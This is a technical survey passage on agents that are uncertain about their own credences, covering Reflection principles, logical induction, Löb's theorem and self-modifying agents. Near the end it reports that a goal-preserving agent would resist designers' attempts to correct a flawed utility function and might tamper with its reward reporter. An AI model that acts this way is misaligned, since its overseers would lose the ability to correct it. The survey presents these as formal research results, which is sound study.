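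The uncertainty shrinks as the agent takes more samples, however. If its credence were 1/2, ten samples would all be heads only once in 1,024 times. Independent noise can therefore keep an agent from learning its credence only if the agent takes few samples. For a failure of introspection to persist through long reflection, the noise would have to be biased in the same direction each time, or something would have to stop the agent from sampling again.

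Noise also makes it hard to say what a Dutch book is. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails. Without noise, a bookie could sell it two tickets for 70 cents each, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. The agent would pay $1.40 and get back $1. With noise, it may refuse one of the tickets, and if the one it buys wins, it gains 30 cents. It will lose money on average, but no set of offers makes the loss certain, even though its credences are incoherent. An agent with coherent credences and noisy choices could also lose money in the same situation.

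If the agent and the bookie both know that the noise is absent, the agent's acts again reveal exactly what it believes, so it doesn't help to ignore the noise and ask whether the underlying credences would lead to a sure loss. Zollman and Dorst consider a compromise in which the agent and the bookie know the agent's initial credences and know that it will act on its later ones, but get no information about what the later ones are. The bookie then has to choose all his bets in advance, so the only possible books are those with fixed options. Ruling out these books is equivalent to requiring Value.

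By this standard, the non-introspective agent is coherent and the unstable agent isn't. Zollman and Dorst admit that the restriction may look cherry-picked, since even a noisy act carries some information that it may be unfair to ignore. They leave open whether a bookie who knew only how noisy the agent was could exploit violations of Reflection. They add that Value is easier to motivate here because it doesn't involve a bookie, so there is no question about what he may know.

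### Deciding with credences one can't identify

Fixed options protect the agent in COIN, but not everyone who is unsure of their own credences. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* (2024) describes Jane, whose credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"). She thinks the two are equally likely. In every world she can buy two tickets for 25 cents each. One pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the other pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

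If Jane's credence is high, she gives 0.3 to the first ticket winning and 0.2 to the second, so she buys only the first, which can't win when her credence is high. If her credence is low, the numbers are reversed, and she buys only the second, which can't win when her credence is low. She therefore loses 25 cents in all four worlds, although her credences in each world obey the laws of probability. Unlike the agent in COIN, Jane doesn't satisfy Total Trust towards her own credences. When her credence in rain is low, it stays at 0.4 even if she supposes that it is at least 0.6.

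Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the fault lies in how Jane makes decisions. They use "decision situation" to mean her credences, her utilities and the acts available to her. Their principle of Anti-Futility forbids her to choose an option if her actual decision situation guarantees that it will turn out worse than the alternative. In a simpler case, Jane has credence 1/2 in rain but is only 50% confident that this is her credence. She is offered a bet that wins her $2 if her credence in rain is not 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is. The bet has an expected value of 50 cents by her credences, but anyone with those credences would lose it.

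Rescorla rejects a similar argument from the philosopher Soshichi Uchii, who thought that an agent certain of a falsehood about its own credences was open to a sure loss. Rescorla compares the agent to someone who bets on heads without knowing that the coin has already landed tails. She will lose, but the loss wasn't guaranteed in any sense that reflects badly on her, because the coin could have landed heads. Jane's credence could likewise have been different. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that the weather can vary while Jane's decision situation stays the same, but her credence can't, because it is part of that situation. Which comparison is better depends on whether we are assessing Jane's choice in her actual state or across all the states she might have been in. The two-ticket case avoids the dispute because Jane loses whatever her credence is.

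One proposal is a "self-confident" version of decision theory. The agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from its credences conditional on its actual decision situation rather than from its unconditional credences. It doesn't have to know what that situation is. Its credences and utilities determine its choice, and the rule makes further use of them. If Jane's credence is high, the rule treats the ticket that requires a low credence as worthless. She buys the other ticket, which costs 25 cents, because her credence in dry weather is 0.4. She gains 75 cents if it stays dry and loses 25 cents if it rains.

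The same rule stops the losses in CUPS. After learning "not 1", the agent's credence in cup 2 is 1/2, but its credence in cup 2 given that it has exactly these credences is 1/3. If it is self-confident, it refuses to pay 49 cents for the ticket, as its earlier self would have wanted. Its acts are dynamically consistent, even though its credences still shift in a predictable direction. In effect, it updates by conditionalization but acts on the credences Schoenfield's rule would give it.

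Isaacs and Levinstein support the rule with Good's theorem. The possible decision situations form a partition, so relative to any set of credences, decisions that take the true situation into account have better expected results. This holds even if the agent never learns which situation it is in. Good's theorem can fail if the available acts are themselves evidence about the world, which complicates the argument. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that conditional credences are more accurate in expectation, and that a decision theory that ranks the less accurate ones higher is mistaken.

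A self-confident agent's own choices can seem very strange to it. For a nickel, it will bet its life that it is in whichever decision situation it is actually in, and it may well expect to die as a result. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but argue that ordinary decision theory can't guide such an agent either. Telling someone to bet according to her confidence in rain doesn't help her decide if she has no idea how confident she is. They imagine a robot, Hal, that can't be made certain of its own credences. Its designer could still choose how those credences lead to acts, and would do better to make Hal self-confident.

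One might ask why the designer should stop there, and not make Hal act as though it were certain of its exact height, or of everything. They answer that decision theory already takes credences, utilities and available acts as inputs, but not an agent's height. This is a principled place to stop, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a rational choice must make sense from the agent's own point of view.

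Whether a self-confident agent can have a middling credence about itself also depends on what credences are. On some views, an agent's credences are whatever best explains its preferences among bets. An agent that would accept a bet at any odds then counts as certain of winning, so its credence could not be middling. Isaacs and Levinstein lean towards the view that credences exist independently of preferences, at least in some artificial agents. They also show how to represent a self-confident agent by treating its comparisons of likelihood as separate from its preferences.

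Zollman and Dorst's dilemma also applies here. A self-confident agent needs a reliable connection between its credences and its acts. If it knows that it has this connection and can observe its own choices, it will soon discover its credences. In COIN, it would see itself turn down a favourable bet on heads and realize that the coin had landed tails. From then on, it would make the same choices under ordinary decision theory.

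## Computable agents that reason about their own credences

Samet's theorem implies that an agent whose credences match its own estimates of them must be certain that it is introspective. But a coherent agent can't be perfectly introspective if it can describe its own credences in a language rich enough for arithmetic. This obstacle is logical, so it affects even an agent that knows exactly what it has learned.

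### A sentence about its own credence

In the models so far, a proposition is a set of worlds. For an introspective agent, no set of worlds can be the proposition "my credence in this proposition is below 1/2". The agent knows its credences, so the proposition would be true in all the worlds the agent considers possible or in none of them. If it were true in all of them, the agent's credence in it would be 1, which would make it false. If it were true in none, the credence would be 0, which would make it true.

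An agent that reasons in a formal language can't avoid such a sentence. Kurt Gödel showed how to give every sentence a code number, so that statements about numbers can serve as statements about sentences. By his diagonal lemma, for any property of sentences that the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. If the language has a symbol for the agent's credences, there is a sentence G such that

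G ↔ C('G') < 1/2,

where 'G' is G's code number. Suppose the agent is coherent, is certain of this equivalence, and is always certain of the exact value of its own credence.

- If its credence in G is below 1/2, it is certain of this and therefore certain of G. But then its credence in G is 1.
- If its credence in G is 1/2 or more, it is certain of this and therefore certain that G is false. But then its credence in G is 0.

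The agent must therefore be incoherent, or else unsure or mistaken about its credence in G. Alfred Tarski used a similar contradiction, which arises from the liar sentence "this sentence is false", to prove that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate.

### Certainty within open intervals

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a repair in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language can't contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function. The agent knows each of its credences to any finite precision, but not exactly. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

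if a < C(φ) < b, then C(a < C('φ') < b) = 1.

An agent with credence 0.7 in φ is certain that this credence is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It follows that if the agent gives positive credence to C('φ') being in [a, b], then C(φ) is in [a, b].

Under this principle, the agent's credence in G must be exactly 1/2. If it were higher, the agent would be certain that it was higher and would reject G. If it were lower, the agent would be certain of that and would accept G. A credence of exactly 1/2 avoids contradiction because every open interval around 1/2 contains values on both sides. The agent is certain that its credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can't tell whether that credence is slightly below 1/2, and it assigns a credence of 1/2 to that possibility. G is false because the agent's credence in it is not below 1/2, but the agent never finds this out.

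The agent can have credence 1/2 that a number is below 1/2, but credence 0 that it is below 1/2 by at least a thousandth, a millionth or any other fraction. This is possible because the agent's axioms don't rule out non-standard models, in which two numbers can differ by an infinitesimal amount.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches a fixed-point proof that such credences exist. For any coherent credence function D, we collect all the true statements that place one of D's credences inside an open interval. Let f(D) be the set of all coherent credence functions that are certain of these statements. We need a C that belongs to f(C). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if, among other conditions, the relation "C belongs to f(D)" is preserved when we take limits of C and D. This is why the intervals must be open. If D's credence in φ is strictly between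 a and b, the same is true of any credence function close enough to D, but an exact value could change with the slightest adjustment.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to compute the credences. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post announcing the result, also warned that the theorem did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty for agents that must trust their own successors. In the comments, one reader wished for a principle that held in both directions. A coauthor of the paper replied that he too would prefer exact statements but could live without them, since he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he writes code.

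Another reader described a decision that the principle doesn't settle correctly. Let G be equivalent to "my credence in G is below 0.1", so that the agent's credence in G is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. A seems to be worth 9. But the principle allows the agent to be certain that it will choose B, and to believe that G would probably be true if it chose A. An agent that evaluates each option by assuming it will choose that option will then take B. The principle constrains the agent's unconditional credences, but not its credences conditional on acts it is certain it won't perform.

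The agent also can't be certain that it satisfies the principle. Suppose it were certain of this and of its own coherence. Let H be equivalent to "my credence in H is below 1". The agent could reason that if H were true, its credence in H would be below 1, and the principle would make it certain of that. It would then be certain of H, so its credence in H would be 1, which contradicts H. The agent would conclude that H is false and have credence 0 in H. But 0 is below 1, so by the principle the agent would be certain that its credence in H was below 1, and therefore certain of H, which contradicts its having credence 0 in H.

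A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves that the agent can't give even a small positive credence to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle. This ruled out a plan to start an agent with some credence in its own reflection principle and strengthen its self-trust by repeated conditioning.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* takes a different approach, based on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It adds a truth predicate and applies introspection only to what is true, so if it is true that the agent's credence in φ is at least r, then the agent is certain of this. This version of introspection is consistent, but some sentences may have no precise credence, only bounds such as 0 and 1.

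### Beliefs as market prices

An agent with limited computing power may also be unsure of its credences because it hasn't finished working them out. Standard probability theory can't represent this. If A entails B, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of B as of A, and 1 + 1 = 2 entails every theorem of arithmetic. A coherent agent that is certain of simple sums is therefore already certain of every digit of π. Conditionalization never changes a credence of 0 or 1, so it can't describe how someone learns a digit by calculating it.

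In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that can learn in this way. They treat its credences as prices in a market that opens once a day. If the agent's credence in φ is 0.7 on day n, anyone can buy or sell, for 70 cents, a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.

A separate deductive process supplies the agent with a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The traders are strategies for buying and selling shares, and a trader's computing time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. We value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that the sentences proved so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. The agent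 is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices.

This requirement is weaker than immunity from Dutch books. A bookie who has proved something the agent hasn't can always make some money, and only an agent that knew all of mathematics could prevent this. A logical inductor may lose such bets, but no efficient strategy can win an unlimited amount from it.

Traders must also respond continuously to prices. Suppose that a share pays out exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys the share at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price trades at every price, so no price can balance the market. If the trader instead buys 10 × (0.5 − price) shares, it buys two at 30 cents, sells one at 60 cents, and doesn't trade at 50 cents, so that price balances the market. In effect, a continuous trader can see prices only to limited precision, much as the agent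 in the open-interval scheme can't know its credences exactly.

The algorithm combines more and more traders into one, keeping each within a budget. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the remaining questions turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. The combined trader's total gain over all days is therefore at most $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

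### What the agent knows about its credences

The main results concern sequences of sentences, because the agent needs time to notice a pattern. They use the following notation.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φₙ | The nth sentence of a sequence that an efficient program can write out |
| Cₙ(φ) | The agent's credence in φ on day n |
| Estₙ(X) | Its estimate of the quantity X on day n, where X is between 0 and 1 |
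| m | A day later than n, which a program can find from n in time polynomial in m |
| x ≈ y | The difference between x and y shrinks to 0 as n grows |
| x ≳ y | Any amount by which x falls short of y shrinks to 0 as n grows |

The introspection theorem concerns statements such as "my credence in φₙ today is between aₙ and bₙ", where the agent's prices and an efficient program determine the bounds. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that:

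- if Cₙ(φₙ) is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, then Cₙ("aₙ < Cₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Cₙ(φₙ) is outside the bounds by more than δₙ, then Cₙ("aₙ < Cₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the credence is very close to one of the bounds. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that

Cₙ(φₙ) ≈ Estₙ("Cₙ(φₙ)"),

which is an approximate version of the averaging condition in Samet's theorem. The agent in COIN violates this condition after tails, but a logical inductor can't keep violating it by any fixed amount on an efficiently computable sequence of sentences.

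Self-referential sentences don't disrupt these results. If each φₙ is equivalent to "Cₙ(φₙ) is below 0.8", the agent's credence in φₙ approaches 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to lower your credence, and becoming confident that it is false gives you a reason to raise it. The agent's credence gets so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side it will end up on. Whereas the paradoxical sentence was false in the open-interval scheme, some of the sentences here are true and others false, and the proportion of true ones comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often.

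### Trusting the later market

The theorem on "no expected net update" is an approximate version of the expectation form of Reflection:

Cₙ(φₙ) ≈ Estₙ("Cₘ(φₙ)").

The reason resembles the Dutch book for Reflection. Suppose the agent's credence in φₙ today is repeatedly lower than its estimate of its credence on a later day m. A trader can buy φₙ and sell shares whose value depends on the later credence. By day m the agent can calculate that credence, so the two holdings cancel out and the trader keeps the difference.

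*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this result alone is compatible with an agent's complete distrust of its later self. An agent with credence 0.5 in a sentence might expect its later self to be an anti-expert, certain of the sentence if it is false and certain of its negation if it is true.

A stronger theorem excludes this. Let Wₙ be a weight from 0 to 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m, and let Xₙ be a quantity from 0 to 1 that an efficient program can describe. Then

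Estₙ("Xₙ × Wₙ") ≈ Estₙ("Estₘ(Xₙ) × Wₙ").

The weight picks out some of the ways the later prices might turn out. In those cases, the agent's present estimate of Xₙ must agree with what it expects its later estimate to be.

To obtain the self-trust theorem, let Xₙ be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and choose a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ. Let Wₙ be 0 if Cₘ(φₙ) is at most pₙ and 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ, with a straight-line rise in between. Then

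Estₙ("Xₙ × Wₙ") ≳ pₙ × Estₙ("Wₙ").

Suppose the agent thinks its later credence in φₙ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8 with a margin of 0.05. The weight is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the agent's estimate of the weight is 0.5. By the inequality, its current credence that φₙ is true and its later credence is 0.9 must be at least about 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 gives a current credence in φₙ of at least about 0.8, conditional on the later credence passing the threshold.

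Total Trust has the same form, but with a sharp threshold and no error term. A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "Cₘ(φₙ) is below 1/2". If the later credence Cₘ(φₙ) is at least 1/2, then φₙ is false. The agent's credence in φₙ given this condition should therefore be about 0, but Total Trust requires it to be at least 1/2.

The gradual threshold avoids the problem because the later credence will be extremely close to 1/2. If the threshold is 0.5 with a fixed margin of 0.01, the weight is almost 0 on either side of 1/2, so the inequality requires almost nothing. If the threshold is 0.49 and the margin is 0.005, the weight is 1 whether the later credence is just above or just below 1/2. The inequality still holds because the agent's present credence in φₙ is about 1/2, which is above the 0.49 threshold. A logical inductor can therefore trust its later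 self in general and still recognize that, if its later credence in this sentence is exactly 1/2, the sentence is false.

The stronger theorem covers more than thresholds. For example, we can choose a weight that is positive only when the later credence is between 0.69 and 0.71. The agent's present credence, conditional on that weight, must then be in the same range, up to an error that shrinks to 0. This is an approximate version of the conditional form of Reflection. It fits the earlier result that Value and Reflection are equivalent when the later self knows its own credences, since a logical inductor knows them almost exactly in the long run.

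But all of this holds only in the limit. Total Trust determines whether an agent should leave a particular decision to its later self, while the theorems about logical inductors guarantee nothing about any particular day or sentence. We could replace the agent's credences on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit in a finite time. There is also no useful bound on how long the errors take to become small. If the agent's estimate of the weight shrinks to 0, both sides of the self-trust inequality do too, so the theorem guarantees little about increasingly improbable conditions.

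Logical induction also doesn't show how an agent could trust itself in COIN or CUPS. Its deductive process is computable, so the agent can learn which sentences it has received. The agent is unsure of its credences because computation takes time and because some sentences refer to those credences, not because it can't tell what its evidence is.

### Changing credences without conditionalizing

A logical inductor can change its credences on a day when it receives no relevant theorem, because it has considered more trading strategies. So its credences tomorrow are not, in general, its credences today conditional on whatever the deductive process adds. However, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning all of an inductor's credences on a sentence consistent with its axioms produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

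*Radical Probabilism* (Abram Demski, 2020) connects this to the philosophy of Richard Jeffrey, whose rule for uncertain evidence appeared in the example of the cloth in dim light above. Demski asks which assumptions force an agent to conditionalize. Suppose observing X makes the agent certain of X and leaves its credences conditional on X unchanged. Its new credence in any A must then be its old credence in A given X. If we also assume that credences change only in response to observations ("empiricism"), every rational change is a conditionalization.

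Radical probabilism keeps the laws of probability but rejects these further assumptions. Jeffrey was uncomfortable with becoming certain of anything through observation. Demski notes that many readers of the forum LessWrong share this discomfort without concluding that updates needn't be Bayesian. Logical induction departs further from the standard picture, because its credences obey the laws of probability only approximately at any given time.

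Without conditionalization, we need another way to distinguish learning from arbitrary changes of mind. We could require that no bookie who knows the agent's present credences but not its later ones can guarantee a profit. This test makes little sense for an agent that is uncertain about mathematics, since its later credences may follow by calculation from facts already available. The test for a logical inductor instead limits the bookie's computing power, rather than his knowledge of the later credences.

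### Evidence that someone has chosen

When someone tells the agent X, the speaker may have chosen what to reveal, like Bonnie when she lifts a cup. The standard advice is therefore to conditionalize on the fact that the speaker said X, not just on X. This resembles Schoenfield's rule of conditionalizing on having learned E. Demski's post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* raises a difficulty for computable agents that try to follow this advice, even if they hear every word correctly.

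In one example of the problem, a listener with computable, coherent credences hears a series of arithmetical sentences. The listener is certain that the speaker is honest and gives positive credence to each program that might be generating the speaker's statements. One such program, L, lists all the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

1. Suppose the listener assumes that the speaker is following L. If X is a theorem, L will eventually produce it. Since the speaker is honest, the listener's credence in X on this assumption must be 1.
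2. If X is refutable, L will eventually produce its negation, so the listener's credence in X must be 0.
3. The listener's credences are computable. We could therefore use them to sort sentences, with every theorem on one side and every refutable sentence on the other.
4. No program can do this, by a standard result in mathematical logic. So no such listener exists.

The contradiction can arise even when L, the listener's model of the speaker, is exactly right, because the listener takes L seriously. To draw the correct conclusion from the speaker's saying X, the listener must know why the speaker said it, and in the worst case this requires knowing everything the speaker will ever say.

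One could avoid the contradiction by allowing the listener to doubt the speaker's honesty or to ignore some of the programs. A logical inductor instead avoids it by not being fully coherent at any finite time. Conditional on the speaker's following L, it can become confident of theorems gradually, without separating them all from the refutable sentences on a single day. Demski regards the argument mainly as a challenge to orthodox Bayesians. The argument also applies to a defence of Schoenfield's rule that treats the step from learning E to conditionalizing on having learned E as routine analysis. For some computable agents, that step would require calculations that no program can perform, even if their evidence is perfectly transparent.

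## Agents that can rewrite their own update rule

An agent that doesn't trust its later self can make decisions now instead of leaving them to that self. An agent that can modify itself, such as a program that can edit its own code, can also change how its later self will update. CUPS gives it a reason to, because an agent that conditionalizes expects to lose money on the 40-cent ticket.

### Choosing a rule before and after looking

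Suppose the agent in CUPS can choose an update rule before Bonnie lifts a cup. It can keep conditionalization, freeze its present credences, or switch to conditionalizing on having learned its evidence. The table shows each rule's value in cents when the agent can buy a 40-cent ticket on cup 2, a 30-cent ticket on cup 1, or both. These figures are a new, unpublished calculation from the CUPS example.

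| Rule | Before the reveal: ticket on cup 2 | Before the reveal: ticket on cup 1 | Before the reveal: both tickets | After conditionalizing on "not 1": ticket on cup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep conditionalization | −6.7 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 10 |
| Freeze present credences | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Conditionalize on having learned | 0 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 0 |

If the agent is offered only the ticket on cup 2, it should pay up to 6.7 cents to freeze its credences. If it is offered both tickets, freezing costs more than it saves, so the agent should pay up to 8.3 cents to avoid it. Conditionalizing on having learned is at least as good as the alternatives in every case.

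After the reveal, an agent that has conditionalized has credence 1/2 in cup 2, so it expects to gain 10 cents from the ticket and no longer endorses the frozen 1/3. Freezing the credences themselves at 1/3 causes no conflict, because no later self reaches 1/2. But an agent that froze only its betting behaviour and let its credences move might pay 6 cents for the freeze, pay another 9 cents to cancel it, and then buy the ticket it had paid to avoid.

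The ranking by accuracy also reverses. Before the reveal, conditionalizing on having learned has a better expected Brier score than conditionalization (0.444 against 0.5). But after the agent conditionalizes on "not 1", it expects conditionalizing on having learned to score 8/9 half the time and 2/9 half the time, averaging 0.556, while conditionalization still scores 0.5.

If the rewritten agent still can't detect what it learned, it can't conditionalize on having learned it. That leaves conditionalization and the freeze, and which is better depends on the tickets the agent expects to see.

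The agent might try to get around this by programming itself to respond to "not 1" with credences of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, without forming any belief about what it learned. This requires some part of the agent to respond differently to "not 1" and "not 3", but so does conditionalization. So an externalist who thinks the agent can conditionalize can't easily deny that it could follow this rule instead. Zendejas Medina raises a better objection, that the resulting credences wouldn't be the ones the agent's evidence supports.

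Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust through choices like these. An agent trusts a later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity, so trust depends on which modifications are possible. In COIN, for example, the agent satisfies Value, so it never has a reason to freeze its credences. But it would prefer to switch to conditionalizing on having learned, which would make it certain of tails whenever the coin landed tails.

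### A successor that relies on the same proofs

An agent that rewrites itself extensively may not be able to calculate what its successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares ask in *Vingean Reflection* how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are much more intelligent. Such an agent has to rely on general facts about how its successor makes decisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 for agents that act only on proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that each agent pursues a goal instead of maximizing expected utility. It performs an act, including building a successor, only if it can prove that the act will achieve the goal.

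Suppose the agent and its successor both use a formal system T. The agent knows that its successor will perform an act only if T proves the sentence φ, "this act will achieve the goal". To conclude that the act will achieve the goal, the agent needs a proof that φ is true if T proves it. This is written □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ".

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. The proof uses another self-referential sentence.

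1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S that T proves to be equivalent to □S → φ.
2. If T proves S, it also proves □S → φ. It can check its own proof of S, so it proves □S as well, and therefore φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □S → □φ.
3. Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives a proof of □S → φ, which is equivalent to S.
4. T has therefore proved S. By checking that proof, it proves □S, and from S and □S it proves φ.

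Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent with a consistent proof system T can't approve a successor just because the successor will also use T. If T could prove that its own proofs about every act are correct, it would prove that every act achieves the goal, including disastrous ones. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system if T can prove that system sound, but that successor will need an even weaker system for its own successor.

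Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) carried out one step of this descent in proof-checking software. They added a strong assumption about infinite sets to a system of higher-order logic, which let the system infer that whatever a copy without the assumption proves is true. The copy lacks the assumption, so it can't use it to justify a further copy. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes another way to avoid the obstacle, in which the second agent may think but not act, so the first agent only has to decide whether to trust the second's conclusions.

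Step 2 relies on a version of positive access, because whenever T proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable in T. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason once they allow self-referential sentences. For example, if a logic includes, for every φ, the principle that φ is true if an agent knows it, then Löb's theorem makes every φ provable. The paper offers two replacement logics. Giving up positive access would block this argument for knowledge, but not the one about T, since a formal system can check its own proofs.

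### Testing a successor

An agent could settle for an automatic test of its proposed successor instead of a proof. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat agents as programs and show that no test that always finishes with a verdict can be right about every proposal. The argument works even with a simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise.

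Suppose the current program scores 0. We can write a successor that runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test accepts it, and outputs 1 if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a successor that is no improvement or rejects a real improvement.

A test can still avoid one of these errors. For example, a test that rejects every proposal never accepts a bad successor, but then the agent never improves. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result about tests is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about other programs. They extend it by showing that randomness doesn't help, even if the test may be wrong up to a third of the time on each proposal, and that no procedure can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one.

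A test can meet both demands if it runs a known, finite number of proposals for a limited time and compares only their scores within that time. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the time-limited score and lowers the true one, so an agent could get steadily worse while passing every test.

### Updateless agents

An agent that maximizes expected utility only has to expect its successor to do well enough, and doesn't need a proof that the successor is sound. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They look for agents whose properties "tile", meaning that an agent with those properties is never motivated to change them.

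Their candidates follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An updateless agent uses the credences it had at the start to choose how to respond to an observation. In CUPS it would decline the 40-cent ticket even after the reveal, so it would have no reason to pay for a freeze.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. The agent could then get the same expected results by pretending to modify itself and behaving as if it had, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance and leaves no separate later self to trust.

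Another version chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press either a green or a red button on each of two occasions. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now, and it would benefit from a modification that made it press green both times. To prove that this version tiles, Demski and colleagues assume that such problems never arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

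They then try an assumption that resembles Value. The agent must expect the best combination of responses, whatever it turns out to be, to do at least as well as any combination it could specify now. A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows this expectation to be off by some amount. It argues that the agent might then still prefer a modification by up to that amount, but no more. For the agent to tile, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learned.

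### Goals that survive modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent would change its own goals. At each step, their agent chooses an act and either the policy or the utility function it will use next. They assume it can make any modification at any time. They also assume that its utility and its beliefs about the environment don't depend on which modifications it makes, so it gets no reward or punishment for the modification itself.

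In one example, an agent earns reward by winning at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest possible score. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have | Present or later policy | Gives itself the highest utility whatever happens |
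| Ignorant | The one it has now | Present policy | Is indifferent to modification, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Later policy | Makes only harmless modifications |

The realistic agent does not change its utility function, because it foresees that its later self would then stop trying to win. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose acts that are optimal by its original utility function. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so adopting a policy that would act badly after some observation would have a lower expected value than keeping the original one, and an optimal agent wouldn't do it.

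*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain won't modify its utility function. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. It applies only to situations the agent reaches, so a later policy may be terrible in situations its own choices never lead to.

Preserving a goal can also be a disadvantage. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist attempts to correct it. If its designers intend its utility function to change as it learns what they value, it will want to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess player tampering with the program that reports its wins.

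The proof also relies on transparent evidence, because the agent's policy takes the complete history of its acts and observations as input. The later self therefore responds to exactly what has happened. The agent in CUPS can't do this, so it may have reason to modify itself even if it is realistic and never makes a mistake.

### Small errors in choosing a successor

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep most of this model but allow the agent to make small errors. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and utility one step later counts γ times as much, where γ is less than 1, so its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ). An ε-optimizer is an agent whose choices fall short of the best possible expected value by at most ε.

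If such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss of future value, measured from step t, can be as large as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

A loss of δ at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹δ when viewed from the agent's first step. The agent may ignore the loss if this discounted value is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come within a factor of γ of this bound.

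With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent can get at most 100. The bound on its loss starts at 0.01, rises to about 1.5 at step 501, and reaches 100 by step 918. Heavier discounting makes the bound reach the maximum sooner. With γ = 0.9, the agent can get at most 10, and the bound reaches 10 by step 67.

The expected loss from this decline is at most ε by the agent's initial standards. The decline is a problem for people who care about the distant future and introduced discounting only to make planning manageable. The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe, so a successor might act disastrously after a very improbable observation, because accepting that risk barely lowers the value the agent expects.

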